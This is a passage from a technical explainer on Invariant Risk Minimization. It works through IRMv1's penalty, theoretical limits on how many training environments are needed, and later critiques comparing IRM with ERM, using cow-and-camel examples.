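This must be zero at both $s = 10$ and $s = 20$. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the expression in brackets must be zero, so $b^2$ must be zero too. That leaves $a^2 = a$, so $a$ is 0 or 1. The only linear rules that satisfy the condition are $\hat Y = 0$, with errors of 20 and 40, and $\hat Y = X_1$, with errors of 10 and 20. IRM selects the second because its errors are lower.

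IRMv1 arrives there only gradually as $\lambda$ increases. The table shows the weights that minimise its objective in this example.

| $\lambda$ | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Error, $s=10$ | Error, $s=20$ | Error if $X_2$ is stuck at 0, $s=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 18.8 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 18.0 |
| 100 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
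| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 7.9 | 15.8 | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.99 | 0.06 | 9.0 | 17.9 | 10.0 |
| No limit (exact IRM) | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10.0 |

A very large $\lambda$ is necessary because the smallest possible penalty for a given weight on $X_2$ is proportional to the fourth power of that weight. Halving the weight makes the penalty 16 times smaller, so a small remaining weight on the gauge adds almost no penalty. The sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues published for a version of this example multiplies the error term by 0.00001 and leaves the penalty unscaled, which is equivalent to $\lambda = 100{,}000$.

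When $\lambda$ is large, training that starts near $\hat Y = 0$ can get stuck there, because the rule halfway between the two invariant ones, $\hat Y = 0.5X_1$, has a total penalty of 125, compared with 0.69 for the ERM solution. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the problem isn't convex, so the result depends on the starting point. Their sample code starts with every weight at 1.

### Two mini-batches

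Neural networks train on small random samples called mini-batches, which give noisy estimates of the derivative. Squaring these estimates makes the penalty too large on average. With mini-batches of 100 examples, the squared estimate for the rule $\hat Y = X_1$ at $s = 10$ averages 4, although the true penalty is 0. For the ERM rule in the same environment, the squared estimate averages about 1.1 and the true penalty is 0.34. Training on these estimates would penalise the invariant rule more heavily than the spurious one.

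Arjovsky and colleagues avoid the bias by drawing two independent mini-batches from the same environment and multiplying their derivatives. The average of a product of independent estimates is the product of their averages, so the noise cancels out in the long run, though any single product can be far off or even negative. The whole procedure is short:

```
choose starting weights for Φ
repeat until training ends:
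    total = 0
    for each training environment e:
        draw separate mini-batches A and B from e
        gA = derivative of the mean loss of w·Φ(x) on A, at w = 1
        gB = derivative of the mean loss of w·Φ(x) on B, at w = 1
        total = total + mean loss on A and B + λ · gA · gB
    change the weights of Φ one small step to reduce total
```

The last step requires the derivative of a product of derivatives, which standard software can compute automatically. The procedure uses the environment labels only to decide which examples go into the same mini-batch, and it never refers to backgrounds or causes.

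In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja and colleagues propose an alternative to IRMv1 for the constrained problem. They give each environment its own classifier on a shared representation and use the average of these classifiers for every prediction. Training adjusts the classifiers in turn, each to lower the risk in its own environment. If training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no environment's risk can be lowered by changing its classifier alone, the average is an invariant predictor. The proof allows non-linear classifiers, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Ahuja and colleagues report accuracy similar to or better than IRMv1's, with less variation between runs.

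### The price of the invariant rule

In Example 1, the invariant rule's error is 11 times that of ERM in one training environment and 21 times in the other. Whether the invariant rule is still the better choice depends on what happens to the gauge. When $X_2$ is stuck at 0, ERM's error at $s = 10$ rises to 18.8, while the invariant rule's stays at 10. If this were the only possible failure, the gauge would have to be stuck more than half the time for the invariant rule to have the lower average error. If the gauge never broke and only $s$ changed, the invariant rule would be better only for $s$ below about 0.9, far outside the range seen in training.

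The case for the invariant rule rests on how badly ERM can fail in other environments. If $X_2$ is stuck at a million, ERM's squared error is nearly $10^{12}$. Arjovsky's doctoral thesis, *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021), uses a variant that makes the danger clearer. All the noise has variance 1, and $X_2 = \beta Y$ plus noise, where $\beta$ is 10 and 20 in training but may be as low as $-200$ later. At $\beta = -200$, ERM's error is about 277, while the error of $\hat Y = X_1$ is 1. Invariant causal prediction could handle this variant because the noise in $Y$ never changes.

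Arjovsky also says that ERM is the right choice when the training environments are random draws from the same population as the future ones and the aim is low average error. In that case, no method does better given enough environments and no further knowledge of the problem. The two training environments in Example 1 are not random draws from the set of environments where the rule must work.

### Minimising the worst training error

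The out-of-distribution risk is the highest error in any environment, so it may seem natural to minimise the highest error in any training environment. This is a form of robust optimisation:

$$\min_f \; \max_{e\in\mathcal{E}_{tr}} \big[ R^e(f) - r_e \big]$$

The constants $r_e$ are baselines that stop a very noisy environment from dominating the maximum. Group DRO applies the same idea to groups such as waterbirds on land.

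Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under standard technical conditions, the robust optimisation solution is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training risks, so robust optimisation amounts to ERM with different weights on the environments. In Example 1, any such weighting acts like a single environment with $s$ between 10 and 20, so the weight on $X_2$ lies between 10/11 and 20/21. With baselines of zero, the environment with $s = 20$ is always the worst, and the solution puts 20/21 on $X_2$, slightly more than ERM does. If $X_2$ is then stuck at 0, the error at $s = 10$ is 19.1, compared with 18.8 for ERM. Using the variance of $Y$ in each environment as its baseline lowers the weight on $X_2$ only to 10/11.

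Arjovsky's thesis distinguishes robustness as a goal from robust optimisation as a method. Robust optimisation minimises the worst error across the training environments. This protects against new mixtures of those environments, but no mixture of countries A and B resembles country C, where the background usually points to the wrong animal. IRM can extrapolate to C because it gives no weight to a clue whose reliability differs between A and B.

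### Matching feature distributions

Researchers in domain adaptation often train a representation so that its outputs have the same distribution in every environment, reasoning that a classifier will work in a new place if the features look the same there. Beery and colleagues took this approach in their unsuccessful attempt to hide the camera's identity from their network.

This is invariance of the features themselves, while IRM requires invariance of the label given the features. In Example 1, the variance of $aX_1 + bX_2$ is

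$$s\,\big[(a+b)^2 + b^2\big] + b^2$$

The distribution of $aX_1 + bX_2$ is the same in both environments only if $a$ and $b$ are both zero, so requiring matching distributions rules out every useful linear feature, including $X_1$. The spread of $X_1$ changes between environments, but the best prediction from it does not, so the invariant rule remains correct under this covariate shift.

Matching can also do harm when the mix of classes changes. Suppose half the animals are cows in one country and 90% are cows in another. If the features have the same distribution in both countries, the classifier must call the same share of animals "cow" in both. A classifier that makes no mistakes in the first country will then be right about at most 60% of the animals in the second. (Arjovsky and colleagues, who give this example with unnamed classes, put the limit at 20%, but a classifier that says "cow"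 half the time must be right about at least 40%.)

A refinement matches the distributions separately within each class, so that cows have the same distribution of features in both countries, and so do camels. This allows the proportion of cows to vary between countries, but not the mix of different kinds of cow. If the second country has more calves, whose outlines are harder to tell from those of other animals, the distribution of outlines among its cows will differ even if each outline is equally strong evidence of a cow in both countries. Arjovsky and colleagues analyse a case of this kind with a finite number of possible inputs and randomly flipped labels, where only the frequencies of the inputs change. The unaltered input is already an invariant representation in this case, but for almost every choice of frequencies, matching within classes rules out both it and every other informative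 representation.

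## Theory: when invariance in training carries over to new environments

IRM's constraints apply only to the training environments, since no data is available from the others, but their purpose is to get good predictions in new environments such as country C. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that a predictor with low training error will have low error in all environments if it is invariant across all of them, relying on standard error bounds for this step. The harder step is to show that a predictor invariant across the training environments is also invariant across the rest. They prove this only for linear models, and later work has found gaps in both steps.

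### Counting environments in the linear case

The theorem concerns regression, where the label is a number. The label is a weighted sum of invariant features $Z_1$ plus noise $\varepsilon$, which averages zero and is independent of those features:

$$Y = Z_1\gamma + \varepsilon, \qquad X = (Z_1, Z_2)\,S$$

The spurious features $Z_2$ may be correlated with the noise, as $X_2$ is in Example 1. The learner sees only the $d$ inputs in $X$, which a fixed matrix $S$ produces by mixing $Z_1$ and $Z_2$. Some linear function of $X$ must recover $Z_1$. The representation Φ is a matrix of rank $r$, so it keeps $r$ independent combinations of the inputs and discards the other $d-r$.

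Suppose a classifier on Φ satisfies the normal equations in every training environment. The theorem guarantees that it is invariant in all environments if the training environments are in "linear general position" and number more than

$$d - r + \frac{d}{r}$$

(The paper's assumption says "more than" this number and its theorem says "at least". The figures below use the stricter version.)

To see where the terms come from, let $x$ be the difference between the weights that the predictor gives to the inputs and the weights of the true invariant rule. The normal equations then require Φ to send the vector

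$$q_e(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[X^{e\top}X^e\big]\,x - \mathbb{E}\big[X^{e\top}\varepsilon^e\big]$$

to zero in each training environment. Φ sends a vector to zero only if it lies in the $d-r$ dimensions that Φ discards. Linear general position means that for any nonzero $x$, the vectors from the training environments spread over more than $d-r$ dimensions. A wrong rule therefore cannot pass in all of them, and only $x=0$ remains.

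The number of environments must exceed $d-r$ because fewer vectors could not span that many dimensions. The extra $d/r$ is needed because the condition must hold for every wrong rule at once. A wrong rule has $d$ adjustable weights, and each environment beyond the first $d-r$ imposes $r$ more conditions on them, so it takes another $d/r$ environments to have as many conditions as weights. With 10 inputs and a representation of rank 2, the formula gives $8 + 5 = 13$, so the theorem needs 14 environments. The table also gives the number for 392 inputs, which is how many values a 14-by-14 picture with a red and a green channel contains.

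| Rank of Φ | Environments needed, 10 inputs | Environments needed, 392 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 784 |
| 2 | 14 | 587 |
| 5 | 8 | 466 |
| 10 | 2 | 422 |

A higher rank requires fewer environments, which Arjovsky and colleagues find encouraging because such a representation also destroys less information. But the rank is limited because Φ has to discard every direction in which the inputs correlate with the noise. In Example 1 the rank can only be 1, so the formula requires four environments, twice as many as the example has.

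More environments of the same kind would not help, because the rule $\hat Y = 0$ passes in every environment that differs only in $s$. The combination $2X_1 - X_2$ is uncorrelated with $Y$ in all of them, so the best weight on it is always zero. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that almost any collection of second-moment matrices is in general position, but this helps little when the environments differ in only one respect. IRM still finds the right rule in Example 1, so the theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic. In their simulations with 20 inputs, three environments were enough for IRM to estimate the causal weights more accurately than ERM did, although the formula would require 13.

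They tried to extend the theorem to nonlinear representations but could not prove that a suitable version of general position usually holds.

### As many environments as spurious features

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed classification and found a simpler threshold. In their model the label $y$ is $+1$ with a fixed probability and $-1$ otherwise, and the features follow normal distributions around it:

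$$z_c \sim N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I), \qquad x = f(z_c, z_e)$$

The $d_c$ invariant features in $z_c$ have the same mean and variance in every environment, while those of the $d_e$ spurious features in $z_e$ depend on the environment. The function $f$ turns both sets of features into the observed input without losing information. Rosenfeld and colleagues assume unlimited data from each of $E$ training environments, so any failure comes from the objective, not from sampling.

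When $f$ is linear, exact IRM returns the best invariant predictor if $E > d_e$, under mild conditions. If $E \le d_e$ and the means $\mu_e$ are linearly independent, some linear representation uses spurious features but still satisfies the IRM constraint, and IRM selects it over the best invariant predictor because it has lower risk.

A spurious feature can pass a test for invariance, as an example with two countries shows. Suppose the background has two spurious features, the greenness of the ground and the height of the vegetation, each with variance 1. For cows they average 2 and 1 in country A, and 1 and 2 in country B; for camels the signs are reversed. Each feature alone has a different relation to the label in the two countries, but their sum averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both. Developers in A and B who received only the sum would therefore fit the same classifier. Suppose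 there is also a shape measurement, again with variance 1, that averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels, and that in a new country the two background features average −2 and −1 for cows.

| Features used | Accuracy in A and B | Accuracy in the new country |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Sum of background features | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| Both | 99.0% | 6.8% |

All three classifiers satisfy the constraint, and IRM chooses the last because it has the lowest training error. If A and B supply equal numbers of pictures, linear ERM chooses the same classifier. The middle row illustrates another result from Rosenfeld and colleagues, which is that below the threshold, a classifier that uses only spurious features can satisfy the constraint and have lower training error than the best invariant predictor.

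A third training country where both background features average 1 for cows would solve the problem. The sum would average 2 there instead of 3, and no other combination of the two features would have the same relation to the label in all three countries. A third country with averages of 3 and 0 would not help, because the sum would again average 3. In general, each additional environment removes one dimension of spurious features, unless its means are a special case like this.

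This count depends only on the number of spurious features, while the one in Arjovsky and colleagues' theorem depends on the number of inputs. For a problem with 10 invariant features, 100 spurious features and 110 inputs, the older formula requires 112 environments and the newer one requires 101. If the same features are spread over 10,000 pixels, the older formula requires 10,991 environments, but the newer one still requires 101. Rosenfeld and colleagues also object that the older theorem does not connect the rank of Φ to what IRM minimises, so it does not guarantee that IRM's solution will have a suitable rank.

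### A predictor that only looks invariant

For nonlinear $f$, Rosenfeld and colleagues show that a representation can nearly satisfy the IRM penalty and still rely on spurious features almost everywhere outside the training data. They construct such a representation, Φ, by hand. In the space of spurious features, they draw a ball around the centre of each class in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of its examples. Inside the balls, Φ outputs only the invariant features. Outside them, it outputs all the features, and the classifier on top weights them as ERM would.

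In the simplified version of the theorem, every spurious feature has variance 1 and the balls have a radius of $\sqrt{\epsilon d_e}$ for some $\epsilon > 1$. The share of training examples outside the balls is then at most

$$p = \exp\!\big(-d_e \min(\epsilon-1,\,(\epsilon-1)^2)/8\big)$$

With 100 spurious features and $\epsilon = 2$, about 4 examples in a million fall outside the balls. The constructed predictor behaves like ERM on those examples, where ERM has the lower training error, and matches the best invariant predictor on all the others. Its penalty shrinks in proportion to $p^2$, apart from a factor that grows with the number and size of the spurious features, so a search for low penalties would be unlikely to rule it out.

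Now suppose the centres for a new environment are at least $(\sqrt{\epsilon}+\delta)\sqrt{d_e}$ away from all the training centres. The predictor matches ERM there on all but a share $q$ of the examples, where

$$q = \frac{2E}{\sqrt{\pi}\,\delta}\,e^{-\delta^2}$$

For ten training environments and $\delta = 3$, $q$ is about 0.0005 and the required distance is 44. A typical example lies about 10 from its own centre. The predictor is wrong on more than $97.5\% - q$ of new examples if the spurious features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough and the training environments are similar enough for one ERM classifier to work in all of them.

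The proof shows only that such a predictor exists. Gradient descent might not find it, and ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a network that switches sharply at the edge of the training data. The construction does rule out a general guarantee that a small penalty leads to invariant behaviour far from the training data. This difficulty isn't specific to IRM, because training data can never determine what a flexible function does where there are no examples. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that if the training environments did cover the whole space, ERM or robust optimisation should do just as well as IRM.

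Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the construction relies on environments that barely overlap, which lets the representation memorise where each one is. Their own counterexample does not require this separation.

### Two bits are enough to separate IRM from IRMv1

Kamath and colleagues reduced the problem to two clues, each with two values. The label $Y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The shape $X_1$ differs from the label with probability $\alpha$, which is the same in every environment, and the background $X_2$ differs from the label with probability $\beta_e$, which depends on the environment. Countries A, B and C fit this model, with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\beta_e$ equal to 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9. For these values, exact IRM and IRMv1 with a very large $\lambda$ give the same rule, which uses only shape.

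It fails when shape is more reliable. With squared error, a rule $w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$ has no penalty in an environment if rescaling it would not reduce the error there. Writing $a = 1-2\alpha$ and $b_e = 1-2\beta_e$, this condition is

$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2\,a\,b_e = w_1a + w_2b_e$$

Subtracting the equations for two environments leaves $2w_1w_2a = w_2$. One way to satisfy this is $w_2 = 0$, which gives the shape rule $aX_1$ and the useless rule that always outputs zero. The other way, in an analysis that Léon Bottou contributed, is

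$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4a^2}}$$

These extra solutions use the background. They exist when shape matches the label more than about 85.4% of the time ($\alpha$ below about 0.146) or, symmetrically, mismatches it that often. Their penalty is zero for every value of $\beta_e$, so adding more environments can't eliminate them.

Kamath and colleagues give an example with $\alpha = 0.1$, training environments with $\beta_e = 0.2$ and $\beta_e = 0.25$, and a new environment with $\beta_e = 0.9$. The losses are half the mean squared error.

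| Predictor | Weight on shape | Weight on background | Loss, $\beta_e=0.2$ | Loss, $\beta_e=0.25$ | Loss, $\beta_e=0.9$ (new) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact IRM | 0.80 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 as $\lambda$ grows without limit | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

IRMv1 matches the ERM solution at $\lambda = 0$ and relies more on the background as $\lambda$ increases, although the penalty is meant to reduce that reliance. It would end at the same rule with any number of training environments, as long as $\beta_e$ is below 0.28 in each.

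The rule escapes the penalty because IRMv1 checks only whether multiplying every prediction by the same number would help. When both clues indicate a cow, the rule predicts 0.96; when shape indicates a cow and the background a camel, it predicts 0.29. The best predictions would be 0.95 and 0.38 in one training environment, and 0.93 and 0.50 in the other. Lowering the high prediction and raising the low one would reduce the error in each environment, but no single multiplier can do both. Exact IRM rejects the rule because it lets $w$ change each output separately. Arjovsky and colleagues left open whether some non-invariant predictors survive both the penalty and the error term, and this example shows that some do.

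However, the damage is to the model's confidence, not its accuracy. In the formulas above, $w_1$ always has a larger magnitude than $w_2$ unless shape is a perfect predictor, so the rule always names the animal that the shape indicates. It is right 90% of the time in the new environment, as exact IRM is. But when shape and background both indicate a cow there, its effective confidence is 98%, while the true probability is 50%. This would harm a system that acts on the probabilities, but a benchmark that reports only accuracy would not show it.

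The same thing happens with the logistic loss when $\alpha$ is below about 0.077. For most photographs of cows and camels, $\alpha$ is probably in that range, since people can usually name the animal from its shape. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with $\alpha = 0.1$, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. IRMv1 lost its advantage in practical training, but it was not clearly worse than ERM, as the theory predicts it would be at the exact minimum.

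### Invariant predictors that do badly

Even exact IRM can select a poor predictor when several are invariant. Kamath and colleagues constructed an example with two clues, each of which has a stable relation to the label only when used alone. One clue is equally informative in every environment. The other is missing more often in some environments than in others, as a camel's hump might be hidden from some camera angles.

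If the clue that is sometimes missing is rarely missing in the training environments, IRM uses it because it gives the lower training error. In an environment where that clue is almost always missing, the loss approaches 0.50, the same as for a rule that always outputs zero. The steadier clue has a loss of 0.47 in every environment. The example is contrived so that no invariant predictor can use both clues, and the losses differ little. Still, it shows that a predictor can be invariant everywhere and have low error only in training, which contradicts the step that Arjovsky and colleagues left to standard error bounds.

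Kamath and colleagues also prove that, for exact IRM, almost any two environments can be enough to identify all the invariant predictors. The result holds if there are finitely many possible inputs and labels, a few numerical settings determine each environment (as $\beta_e$ does in the two-bit model), and the probability of every combination of input and label is an analytic function of those settings. An analytic function is one whose values on any small interval determine it everywhere. They show that continuity is not enough with a counterexample in which one range of settings changes only the reliability of the background, and settings beyond that range start to change the reliability of shape. Training environments from the first range contain no evidence of this later change.

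The proof for IRMv1 requires a continuous range of training environments, so it does not cover a finite number. The two-bit model is an exception because any two of its environments determine which rules have no penalty, but some of those rules are wrong.

### Samples that are too strict or too lenient

The results so far assume that the learner knows each environment's distribution exactly. With a finite sample, the measured relation between shape and label will differ slightly between environments even if the true relation is the same. Kamath and colleagues imitated this by changing $\alpha$ from 0.25 in three environments to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251. The only rule that then satisfied the exact version of IRMv1's constraint was the one that always outputs zero. With a finite penalty, IRMv1 behaved much as it did on the unperturbed environments while $\lambda$ was small, but as $\lambda$ grew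 it abruptly switched to the zero rule. A larger $\lambda$ is therefore safe only with more data.

A flexible network has the opposite problem, because it can satisfy the constraint on the training sample without being invariant at all. Consider a training example with margin $m$. Multiplying the network's output by $w$ gives a logistic loss of $\log(1+e^{-wm})$, whose derivative at $w=1$ has size

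$$\frac{m}{1+e^{m}} \approx m\,e^{-m}$$

for large $m$. The table shows what happens if every example in an environment has the same margin.

| Margin | Loss | Size of the derivative | IRMv1 penalty (its square) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.033 | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 0.00045 | 0.0000002 |
| 20 | 0.000000002 | 0.00000004 | about $2\times10^{-15}$ |

With a $\lambda$ of 100,000, the penalty still adds 0.02 to the objective at a margin of 10, but only about $10^{-10}$ at a margin of 20. A network that already classifies every training picture correctly can raise its margin from 10 to 20 just by doubling its output.

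This holds whichever features produced the margins. In countries A and B, the background rule incurs a penalty because its accuracy differs between them. A network that follows the background and also memorises the cows on sand and camels on grass is right 100% of the time in both, so its training errors no longer differ between the countries and the penalty can't detect its reliance on the background. If the network had learned nothing about shape, it would be right on about 80% of new pictures from country A and 90% from country B, so a penalty computed on held-out pictures would still reveal the problem.

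Squared error has the same weakness, since its derivative is zero whenever the prediction equals the label. Logistic loss also complicates the definition of invariance. When a classifier can separate the data perfectly, there is no best $w$, because a larger one always lowers the loss. Kamath and colleagues therefore require $w$ to come within any chosen distance of the lowest possible loss. A network that has memorised its training sample meets that requirement in every training environment, regardless of what it has learned about cows.

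This failure can occur with any number of environments, unlike those caused by having too few. It requires only that the network can fit all its training data, as large image networks often can.

### Causes are the smallest invariant set

Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, describes exactly which of the subsets of observed variables tested by Peters and colleagues are invariant. A subset is invariant if the whole distribution of $Y$ given that subset is the same in every environment. The invariant subsets are those that contain all the direct causes of $Y$ and none of its effects, direct or indirect. There are usually several, and the smallest is the set of direct causes.

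For example, suppose rainfall affects how much feed a cow gets, feed determines her milk yield, and the yield determines the farm's income from milk. Then feed alone is an invariant set for predicting the yield, and so is feed together with rainfall. No set that includes income is invariant if the price of milk varies between environments.

The result depends on three assumptions. First, no environment may change how $Y$ depends on its causes. Second, the environments must differ enough to show that any set of variables containing an effect of $Y$ is not invariant. Third, they must differ enough to show the same for any set that leaves out a cause. If feed never varied between farms, for instance, the empty set would be invariant too. The second and third assumptions can fail separately, and neither can be fully checked from data. In Patel's simulations, a cautious version of the method failed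 safely when the third assumption was weakened, returning almost nothing.

This lack of uniqueness matters more to someone looking for causes than to someone making predictions. Once feed is known, rainfall adds no information about the yield, so the best prediction from both is the same as the best prediction from feed alone. The result is therefore compatible with Arjovsky and colleagues' claim that only one predictor is invariant across all valid interventions. It doesn't support IRM for photographs, because it concerns subsets of observed variables, not features that a network has to construct.

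Patel's experiments all use synthetic data. In one of them, with 1,000 variables and five environments, a linear version of IRMv1 picked out four variables, none of which was a cause of $Y$, but this result comes from only eight datasets. The experiments also showed that environments that differ greatly are the most informative but make it harder to test for invariance, because they have few feature values in common. One standard test wrongly rejected the true causes almost every time.

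### What a stronger penalty does

IRMv1 users also have to choose $\lambda$. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, borrow a method from the physics of phase transitions to predict how a model's reliance on a shortcut changes as a penalty grows. (Lev Landau developed the method to describe changes such as the loss of magnetism in heated iron.) They study a feature whose weight in the final prediction is a product of two adjustable weights, $\beta = w\theta$, as in a very small two-layer network. When the shortcut's weight is small, only the lowest powers of $w$ and $\theta$ in the penalty matter much. In their basic model, the weight at the end of training is

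$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\!\big(0,\ |a| - \sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m + \lambda_4\gamma}$$

Here $a$ is the feature's correlation with the label, $\mu$ is the strength of an ordinary penalty on large weights, $\gamma$ measures how much the feature varies between environments, and $m$ is the curvature of the training loss. The penalties with strengths $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ have lowest-order terms that are quadratic and quartic in $w$ and $\theta$. The table uses $a = 0.5$, $\mu = 0.1$ and $\gamma = m = 1$.

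| Penalty strength | Shortcut weight, quadratic penalty | Shortcut weight, quartic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 2.4 | 0 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.004 |

A quadratic penalty removes the shortcut completely at a finite strength. A quartic one only keeps shrinking it.

IRM belongs to the quartic kind, which is easy to check for squared error. If $c_e$ is the average of feature times label in environment $e$ and $q_e$ is the average of the squared feature, IRMv1's penalty there is

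$$(c_e\beta - q_e\beta^2)^2 = c_e^2\beta^2 - 2c_eq_e\beta^3 + q_e^2\beta^4$$

Since $\beta$ is a product of two weights, the $\beta^2$ term is fourth order in those weights. So no finite $\lambda$ should remove a shortcut entirely, which is consistent with Example 1.

The negative middle term makes the path less predictable. Wang and colleagues expect that reliance on a feature may rise and fall as $\lambda$ increases, with sharp drops at large values, and they observed such irregular paths in small networks. The formula also suggests that the penalty can harm invariant features, because near $\beta = 0$ it pushes every predictive feature towards zero, stable or not. A stable feature avoids this push only near its full weight, $c/q$, where the penalty vanishes again. In the experiments, which covered many methods besides IRM, stable features were also harmed earlier with 256 examples per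 environment than with 8,192. The theory covers models with a few identifiable features and does not establish which $\lambda$ would suit a large image network.

### What a collection of photographs could satisfy

Some of the assumptions are realistic for photographs. People can record which country or camera each picture came from, and if annotators follow the same rules everywhere, the relation between a clearly visible animal and its label should be stable. Two environments, such as two countries, are also enough by Rosenfeld and colleagues' count if the only spurious feature in the cow-and-camel problem is whether the ground is green or sandy.

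Beery and colleagues trained on ten cameras, which could rule out at most nine independent spurious features. Real scenery varies in more ways than that, and the differences between these cameras in vegetation or lighting alone probably take several numbers to describe. Collections with hundreds of locations can rule out more, provided that the locations differ in many independent ways.

Pixels don't satisfy the linear assumption, because moving a cow across the frame is not a linear change. The features that a trained network passes to its last layer may come closer to satisfying it, since Kirichenko and colleagues found roughly additive outputs. But ResNet-50 passes 2,048 features to its last layer, and the theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues would require 1,969 environments for a linear representation that kept 100 dimensions of them.

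Overlap between environments depends on how people collected the pictures. Countries A and B both have cows on grass and cows on sand, so we can compare how the same background relates to the label in each country. Fixed cameras allow almost no such comparison, so they are closer to the separated environments in Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction.

The hardest assumption to defend is that a few smoothly varying settings describe all environments. It is plausible when environments differ in the share of cows that stand on grass, which can be 80%, 90% or 10%. It is much less plausible when a new camera takes infrared pictures and all the training cameras used a white flash, because the training data included no variation of that kind.

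## Theory: when IRM should beat, tie with or lose to ERM

Both ERM and IRM may fail on pictures from a new infrared camera, so knowing when IRM fails isn't enough to choose between them. The choice depends largely on how the animals, backgrounds and labels came to be correlated. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues compare the two methods using causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Every diagram has an arrow from the animal's shape to the label, but the diagrams differ in how the background is connected to the label.

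### A tie under covariate shift

In the simplest diagram, the only arrow runs from shape to label. For example, an annotator names the animal in each photograph by its shape. Background and label may still be correlated, because photographers prefer cows on grass or because someone selected such pictures. But once the shape is known, the background adds no information about the label, so the expected label given the whole photograph is the same in every country, which makes this a case of covariate shift.

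With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, ERM learns that expected label. It is also the best invariant predictor, so IRM learns the same one. Ahuja, Wang and colleagues show that the two methods also need similar amounts of data. They analyse a version of IRM that minimises training error among predictors whose average IRMv1 penalty is at most $\epsilon$. Suppose training chooses from a finite set $H$ of predictors that includes the right one. To come within $\nu$ of the lowest possible risk with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to have this many examples:

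$$n_{ERM} > \frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}, \qquad n_{IRM} > \max\left\{\frac{8L^2}{\nu^2}\ln\frac{4|H|}{\delta},\ \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}\right\}$$

Here $L$ is the largest possible loss and $L'$ is the largest possible size of its derivative with respect to $w$. With a million predictors, $L = L' = 1$, $\nu = \epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, ERM needs about 14,000 examples and IRM about 14,600. Tightening the limit on the penalty to $\epsilon = 0.01$ raises IRM's figure to about 590,000. These sample sizes guarantee success, but either method may succeed with far fewer examples.

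The proof also assumes that every possible picture can occur in every environment, which is untrue of fixed cameras.

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues simulated a regression with ten inputs and two environments, and measured the squared distance between the learned and true weights. With 50 examples, the distance was 0.65 for ERM and 0.57 for IRM. With 2,000, it was 0.018 for ERM and 0.035 for IRM. They see no clear winner, although ERM did better at each of the three largest sample sizes.

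### A win when the background reveals the label's mistakes

Now suppose a clerk looks at each animal and registers its species, getting a quarter of them wrong. Keepers then send the animals registered as cows to pasture and those registered as camels to sand. If the label is the register entry, the causal arrows run from shape to label and from label to background. A camel registered as a cow stands on grass, so the background contains information about the clerk's mistakes that the camel's shape doesn't.

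This story fits the two-country example if keepers follow the register 80% of the time in country A and 90% in country B. ERM predicts from the background there, and more pictures from A and B would not change that. ERM's rule fails in country C, where keepers usually do the opposite of what is in the register.

A hidden common cause, or confounder, has a similar effect. Blowing dust might make the clerk misidentify animals and also show up as haze in the photograph. ERM then learns to treat haze as a sign that shape and label disagree. This rule makes predictions worse at a site where the haze is morning mist and the clerk makes no extra mistakes.

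Ahuja, Wang and colleagues prove that IRM can avoid both traps when the label is a weighted sum of invariant features plus noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the squared distance between IRM's weights and those of the invariant rule is at most $\epsilon$ if

$$n > \frac{16L'^4}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$$

Halving the distance therefore takes 16 times as many examples. ERM's weights converge to different values, however much data it has.

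The guarantee requires bounded variables and noise with the same variance in every environment. The set of candidates must include the invariant rule and exclude rules with weights close to zero. This exclusion removes the useless rule $\hat Y = 0$, which would otherwise pass the invariance test. The environments must also satisfy a stronger form of Arjovsky and colleagues' general-position condition, which takes about two environments per input. If the label depends on the invariant features through a polynomial of degree $p$, the required number of environments grows like the number of inputs to the power $p$. With ten inputs and a cubic polynomial, a developer would need roughly a thousand environments, so the number of environments would probably be the limit long before the number of examples.

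ERM's permanent bias may also be small. In a simulated regression with a confounder, ERM's squared distance from the true weights was 1.48 with 50 examples, compared with 0.59 for IRM. With 2,000 examples, both were at 0.07, which Ahuja, Wang and colleagues attribute to ERM's very small permanent bias in this setup. IRM's advantage there was with small samples, the opposite of what the theory emphasises.

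### Cows and camels are a hard case

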